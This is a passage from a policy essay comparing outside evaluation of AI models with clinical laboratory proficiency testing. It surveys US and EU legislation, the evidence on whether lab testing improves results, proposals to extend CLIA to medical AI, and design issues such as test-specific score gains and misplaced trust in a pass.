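The rules for delaying publication should also depend on the finding. If an evaluator discovers a way to make a model leak passwords, the developer should have time to fix it before anyone publishes the method. A low accuracy score is much less useful to attackers. If the developer gets three months to improve its model and the report then gives only the new score, customers will never learn that the product they had been using was worse than advertised. The report should give both scores, with dates.

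In the United States, a 1988 law requires the government to make clinical laboratories' proficiency results available to people who ask for them, with explanatory information where appropriate. NIST publishes the results of its face recognition tests and names each developer. Buyers of AI models, like buyers of face recognition software, compare products before choosing one, so publishing named results would suit them better than making them ask.

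### What the law requires

Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws and bills on outside evaluation as of October 2026. Very little of this legislation would make a developer prove an everyday accuracy figure. In the table, "IVO" stands for independent verification organisation, the licensed outside body described earlier.

| Law or proposal | Who or what is evaluated | By whom | Compulsory? | What it covers |
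|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Mainly AI models, and some systems | IVOs designated by a state agency | No | Safety and risk |
| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | Nobody; the law registers auditors | AI auditors on a state register | Only registration, by 2029 | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | AI systems whose companies take part | Up to five IVOs approved by the state | No | Risks and harms in standards set by the state |
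| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Competent, financially independent auditors | Yes, every year from 2028 | Catastrophic risks |
| Great American AI Act, federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier models | IVOs licensed by CAISI | Proposes audits twice a year | Catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER AI Act, federal bill, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce | Would be, twice a year | Catastrophic risks |

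California's SB 813 gives evaluators official recognition but does not require anyone to hire them. If developers can choose which designated organisation to use, pay it and keep a poor result to themselves, the arrangement will have the same weakness as the credit-rating agencies. Connecticut's pilot lets companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives them a reason to take part but also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them, so the state will need to check the evaluators' work. Connecticut's programme looks the most suited to covering everyday reliability, since the state sets the standards and they apply to AI systems in use, but whether it does will depend on what those standards contain.

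Illinois is the only one of these states to require outside audits of developers, and the auditors must be financially independent of frontier companies. If the developer hires the auditor, this can hardly mean that no money passes between them. A rule against auditors holding shares in developers or depending on one client would be easier to apply. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for IVOs, which the state could revoke if the organisation lost its independence.

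The federal discussion draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would make it safer to publish a finding that a powerful company disliked, but it would also protect an evaluator that carelessly approved a bad product. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

The American focus on catastrophe leaves out most of the errors customers encounter. Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft bill, which Kalkar and colleagues report would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A medical model that got one dose in fifty wrong would fall outside these categories, however many patients it harmed. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a wider scope that includes harm from systems that perform unreliably.

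European law deals with both kinds of risk in separate rules. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations are in this category. The Act does not require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

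The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds outside evaluation. Signatories agree to test their models for systemic risks and to have qualified independent evaluators do so too. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar in safety to one that has already gone through the process, or if they have made reasonable efforts and found no suitable evaluator. The main risks in the Code are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code does not require outside checks of how often a model gives ordinary customers the right answer.

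The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems come much closer to that question. They cover uses such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and some medical devices. Such a system has to be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions have to state how accurate it is and how the provider measured this. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider checks its own compliance. Medical devices and some biometric systems may need approval from an outside body.

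The Act also helps companies that build on somebody else's model. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose models have to give these companies information about the model, while protecting trade secrets. A firm that makes hiring software could use that information to decide what to test. It would still have to measure the accuracy of its own product, and an employer that bought the software would usually have to rely on the firm's own account of the result.

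## Does proficiency testing make results more reliable?

Laboratories' proficiency testing scores have improved a great deal since the practice became widespread. There is much less evidence that patients' test results have also become more reliable. That improvement would matter more to anyone who wants to copy the system for AI.

### Scores after testing became compulsory

American laboratories had until January 1994 to comply with a rule requiring proficiency testing. Earlier federal rules had covered only about one laboratory in nine, so most of the others were new to federal oversight. *Clinical Laboratory Performance on Proficiency Testing Samples* (1996), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, covers about 1.2 million scores from 17,058 laboratories in that first year. Hospital and independent laboratories, which had been regulated before, performed satisfactorily in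 97% of rounds, compared with 89% for laboratories in doctors' offices and 94% for other newcomers.

Edson (2005), in *Proficiency Testing Accuracy in the United States*, followed the next ten years at the American Proficiency Institute, a scheme provider that serves doctors' offices, clinics and small hospitals. The share of laboratories that failed fell sharply:

| Test | Failed in 1994 | Failed in 2004 |
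|---|---|---|
| Urine cultures containing bacteria | 35% | 7.3% |
| Gonorrhoea cultures | over 23% | 6% |
| Throat cultures containing bacteria | nearly 15% | under 3% |
| Cholesterol | nearly 19% | 3.2% |

These figures come from the provider's own records, and they compare whichever laboratories were its customers in each year.

The regulator, CMS, reported an even faster improvement, with the share of scores showing no failures rising from 69.4% in 1995 to 87.4% in 1996. Laboratories are very unlikely to have become that much more accurate in a year. Part of the rise may reflect laboratories learning to fill in the forms and return them on time. CDC's figures for 1994 average about 93% satisfactory, so the two agencies must have counted failures differently.

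Results from other countries are mixed. *Implementation of GeneXpert MTB/Rif proficiency testing program* reports that the share of sites with unsatisfactory scores in a Ugandan scheme for tuberculosis tests fell from 12.5% in 2016 to 3.7% in 2018. But Brazilian laboratories that count CD4 cells, a type of immune cell that HIV destroys, did not improve over ten rounds between 2011 and 2015. The figures in *External quality assessment for CD4 + T-lymphocyte count test* give an average failure rate of 11.4% of laboratories in the first five rounds and 10.7% in the last five.

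### Better laboratories or just better scores?

In *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (2008), a report for CDC, Peterson, Hill and colleagues examined the evidence with a panel of laboratory staff, scheme providers and accreditors. They found no study clearly showing that proficiency testing reduces errors in patients' results. They do not doubt that experience with proficiency testing reduces failures in the tests themselves, but this could happen for several reasons.

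Laboratories may learn how to pass proficiency tests as they get used to the samples and report forms. Providers also improve the samples and forms, but neither change helps patients.

Instruments and methods also got better. Peterson and colleagues count this as a likely benefit of proficiency testing, because a bad score can lead a manager to replace a poor analyser. But manufacturers would surely have improved their analysers anyway, and we cannot tell from the scores how much of the improvement the testing caused.

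In *The Validity of Proficiency Testing*, Lawson, Tholen and colleagues (1995) used data from a College of American Pathologists (CAP) testing programme to try to separate the effect of experience with the scheme from general progress. In routine chemistry, 7.4% of results were unacceptable in a laboratory's first year of participation and 5.6% in its fourth. Performance improved significantly over time in all four specialties they analysed, but the separate effect of experience was less clear. It was statistically significant in all four specialties among the larger group of laboratories followed from 1991 to 1993, but in none among those followed from 1987 to 1993. Experience probably helps, but part of the improvement would have happened without it.

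Failure rates may also fall because weak laboratories stop doing the test. Suppose 80 good laboratories each fail 5% of rounds and 20 poor ones fail 50%, so the overall failure rate is 14%. If half the poor ones stop, the rate drops to 10% although no laboratory has improved. Patients may still benefit if the laboratories that stop send their samples to better ones, but may not if they switch to simpler tests that are exempt from proficiency testing.

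In 2006 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the share of American laboratories subject to inspection and proficiency testing had fallen from about 30% in 1998 to about 19% in 2005. Failures had declined among laboratories in doctors' offices, but GAO could not tell whether those laboratories had improved or the weak ones had dropped out. Among laboratories inspected by the College of American Pathologists, mostly in hospitals, the share with repeated failures rose from 4.1% in 1999 to 6.8% in 2003.

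CMS said the law had improved laboratory quality. CLP's *COLA Says GAO Report Fails to Recognize Improvements in Laboratory Quality* reports that COLA, which mainly inspects doctors' offices, objected that GAO had left out its data. Serious faults had generally declined in laboratories that COLA had inspected over several years. This is better evidence than a simple average, but it excludes laboratories that did not stay with COLA.

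The same problem affects smaller studies. *The Italian External Quality Assessment Program for Cystic Fibrosis Sweat Chloride Test* reports significant improvement in eleven laboratories that took part continuously. Departures cannot explain the trend, because the same eleven were followed throughout, but laboratories that stay in a scheme may be keener than most to improve. Voluntary participation can also be very uneven. *Status of Quality Control for Laboratory Tests of Medical Institutions in Korea* found that an average of 1.9% of South Korean clinics that did laboratory tests took part between 2009 and 2018, compared with all of the largest hospitals. A voluntary AI scheme could easily test only the developers that need it least.

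### Do patients get more accurate results?

*Quality assurance for HIV point-of-care testing and treatment monitoring assays* is more positive than Peterson and colleagues' review. It describes the evidence that participation improves testing performance as strong, and cites programmes with more than a hundred laboratories in over 40 countries, where scores rose with participation. The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because these scores are again mostly from test samples. The studies of blind testing showed that laboratories can do noticeably worse on samples they believe are routine.

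The best reason to expect proficiency testing to benefit patients is that laboratories often find and fix faults after they fail. Peterson and colleagues cite a CAP study in which laboratory directors investigated repeated unacceptable results. Half of the investigations found and corrected a technical problem, such as a faulty instrument or method, and only 4.4% of the failures came from the format or materials of the test. A repaired analyser gives better results for patients as well as in the proficiency test. Even small corrections can matter. Buchta and colleagues mention research in which a 2% bias doubled false positives in screening for diabetes and high cholesterol.

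There is also good evidence that proficiency testing can identify poor laboratories. Lawson and colleagues compared laboratories' bias on test samples with their bias on the control material they run every day. The correlation was 0.79 for glucose and between 0.49 and 0.60 for three other tests. Poor performance tended to persist. In chemistry, 5.1% of laboratories were in the lowest group three years running, about six times as many as expected by chance.

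Buchta and colleagues describe a study that connects test scores with a medical decision. Doctors use a blood test to help decide whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack, and the European guideline allows 1% of patients to be put in the wrong category. The error rate was 0.0001% at laboratories that passed their external quality assessment and 2% at those that failed. This gives hospitals a good reason to choose a laboratory that passes, but it doesn't show that taking the assessment made any laboratory better. The assessment may only have identified laboratories that were already better.

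Proficiency testing does not always improve results. Buchta and colleagues report that laboratories became no better overall at detecting the COVID-19 virus during the pandemic, despite early and repeated rounds. They also cite a large international study of blood-group and related tests, in which laboratories' error rates seemed to depend on the support they got from the scheme provider after a wrong result, but not on whether the law required quality standards. If that holds more widely, a provider that helps participants find the cause of a failure will improve results more than one that only publishes scores.

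Researchers could settle much of this with a trial in which laboratories join a new scheme at randomly chosen times. They would retest leftover patient samples from all the laboratories, including those still waiting to join. Such a trial is difficult where proficiency testing is already compulsory. Until someone runs one, it is reasonable to believe that proficiency testing prevents some errors, but nobody can say how many.

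### Proposals to copy the system for medical AI

According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated after they are deployed. Several groups have proposed adapting CLIA, the American law on laboratories, to fill this gap.

In *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Jackson, Sendak and colleagues compared CLIA's quality requirements with what clinical AI needs and found enough overlap to propose a modified version of CLIA for AI. Hospitals and their professional staff would be accountable for how well an AI tool works for as long as they use it, alongside central approval of products. They are surprised that the laboratory model has received so little attention in national discussions.

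Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024) published a similar proposal, *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, about a week later. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the health policy institute where Herman and Weissman are fellows, the three would copy three features of laboratory regulation. Every laboratory has a director who answers for its results, staff keep checking that each test still works, and riskier tests get more scrutiny. Local checks matter because patients, and even the definitions of data, differ between hospitals. The three also warn that the balance between safety and innovation in laboratory regulation is fragile. They leave open who would pay and expect software vendors to object to the burden.

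In *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a professional society, recommends external quality assessment programmes for healthcare AI, modelled on proficiency testing. Professional societies, regulators and accreditors would develop them together. ADLM warns that if insurers pay for an AI tool's output but not for monitoring it, hospitals will have a reason to install tools quickly and check them poorly.

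In a shorter position statement, *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, ADLM asks Congress to extend CLIA to AI and asks developers to give laboratories the access they need to verify a tool. ADLM points out that even an AI model that never changes can become less accurate when the hospital buys a different analyser or starts to treat different patients. The statement covers tools that make predictions or classifications from laboratory data, but not generative AI. ADLM has an interest in the outcome, since its members would do much of the new work.

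These proposals would test hospitals, rather than developers, in the way clinical schemes test laboratories. A scheme could send the same test cases to hundreds of hospitals that use one AI product and find out which had installed it badly, much as clinical schemes compare users of the same analyser. If all the hospitals got the same wrong answers, the fault would probably lie in the product. Such a scheme would check the developer's published figures only indirectly, but it would measure something closer to what patients experience.

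### How far does the comparison hold for frontier models?

A laboratory measures a defined quantity, such as the concentration of sodium in blood, while a frontier model may do tasks as different as drafting a contract and repairing software. Buchta and colleagues note, however, that the quantity is poorly defined for many laboratory tests, because a protein can exist in several forms and different methods detect different ones. Still, CLIA's list of tests that required proficiency testing had only 86 entries when CMS described it in the early 2000s, and nobody could list everything people ask a frontier model to do.

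Genetic laboratories face a smaller version of this problem because they test for far more genes than a provider could make samples for. Peterson and colleagues recommend testing the steps that many genetic tests share, such as copying DNA and reading its sequence. An AI scheme could similarly test shared skills, such as extracting figures from a document or noticing that information is missing. These tests would help explain failures, but a model that does each step well may still combine them badly, so a claim about a whole job, such as summarising hospital records, needs a test of the whole job.

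There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than laboratories. About 36,000 American laboratories were subject to proficiency testing in 2005. Peterson and colleagues say a group needs at least 20 members for a stable average, and there are too few frontier developers to form one. Scoring against independently established answers would remove the need for a group average, and enrolling hospitals or other customers as participants would make the group large enough to produce one. Neither makes it possible to hide which developers were tested. A provider can publish a useful anonymous summary of results from thousands of laboratories, but with six developers most readers could guess which one came last.

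A laboratory's past results are some guide to its current performance because its staff and equipment seldom change all at once. An AI developer, however, can replace its whole model overnight. With testing three times a year, a new version could go unchecked for up to four months, which may be most of the time it is on sale. A scheme for AI should therefore run a testing round whenever a new version comes out, and use the small weekly checks described earlier to catch unannounced changes.

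New questions in each round prevent a model from repeating memorised answers, but they do not stop a developer from training it on the scheme's style of question. A model could learn to pass in this way much faster than a laboratory could. Suppose a model's error rate on the scheme's questions falls from 10% to 4% over a year, while its error rate on a sample of real customers' requests falls only from 10% to 9%. Most of the apparent improvement would then be specific to the test. The provider has to collect real requests from the start, because the comparison needs an error rate from before the developer began preparing for the test.

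AI is easier to test in other respects. A provider can use far more test items than would be practical in a laboratory scheme, and it can return results within hours. By contrast, Peterson and colleagues mention laboratories that had to analyse the next round's samples before they received the report on the previous one.

Being able to rerun an old version is even more useful. Nobody can test a laboratory as it was in 1994 on samples from 2004, so it is hard to know whether the samples became easier. If a developer keeps January's model available, the provider can give June's questions to both that model and the new one. If the old model's score rose by more than chance could explain, that would mean the questions had become easier.

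A provider could test whether its own scheme works by listing 20 kinds of task and choosing ten at random for public testing. It would use ordinary customers' requests to measure errors on all 20 before the scheme starts and a year later. If errors fell just as much on the untested tasks, the scheme would have had little visible effect. This design would tend to understate the benefit, because the developer might fix a general fault and so improve both groups, but it would still provide better evidence than laboratory medicine has collected in several decades.

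### Could a pass do harm?

Critics can fairly object that a pass may make people trust a laboratory or a model more than they should. The GAO inquiry followed a scandal at Maryland General Hospital, whose laboratory had sent patients questionable HIV and hepatitis results, as CLP recounts. GAO found that oversight of American laboratories was patchy in practice, though it looked strict on paper. Presenting the findings in *Clinical Labs*, Aronovitz (2006) told Congress that 274 laboratories had the same serious fault in consecutive inspections between 1998 and 2004, and that CMS imposed sanctions on only 30 of them. COLA concluded that three laboratories had cheated on proficiency tests by sending the samples elsewhere. All three carried on testing, although the law required them to lose their certificates for at least a year.

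Even an honest pass may be weak evidence that a laboratory is reliable. Buchta and colleagues note that nearly all laboratories can usually meet regulators' standards. In the earlier example, a laboratory that is right only 70% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of passing a year of American testing. If 5% of laboratories were that bad and the rest were right 90% of the time, about 2.8% of those that passed would be bad. Choosing a laboratory that passed would therefore roughly halve a hospital's risk of getting a bad one, which is useful but much less than most people would expect from an official certificate.

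AI tests can mostly avoid this weakness by using more questions. A model that is right 70% of the time would have almost no chance of passing a test of 1,000 representative questions with a pass mark of 80%.

Adding questions to a test does not help when people apply its result to situations the test did not cover. Proficiency testing mainly checks the analysis of a sample, and Peterson and colleagues note that it typically misses errors made before or after that step, such as a doctor ordering the wrong test. Similarly, an AI test that starts with a clear, complete question misses errors that arise when a hurried doctor forgets to mention a patient's other medicines. This is another reason to publish a specific error rate and not just a pass.

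Without outside tests, buyers would often rely on the developer's own figures, but an outside pass may persuade them to stop checking for themselves. Suppose a hospital's AI tool is wrong 5% of the time and staff catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of answers reach patients with a mistake. The hospital then buys a tool that has passed an outside test and is wrong only 3% of the time. If staff relax and catch only half of the errors, 1.5% of answers will reach patients with a mistake. Patients would be worse off even though the test result was correct. To detect this, a testing scheme would have to measure the errors that staff miss as well as those the tool makes. It could, for example, ask a few hospitals to slip known mistakes into the answers their staff review.
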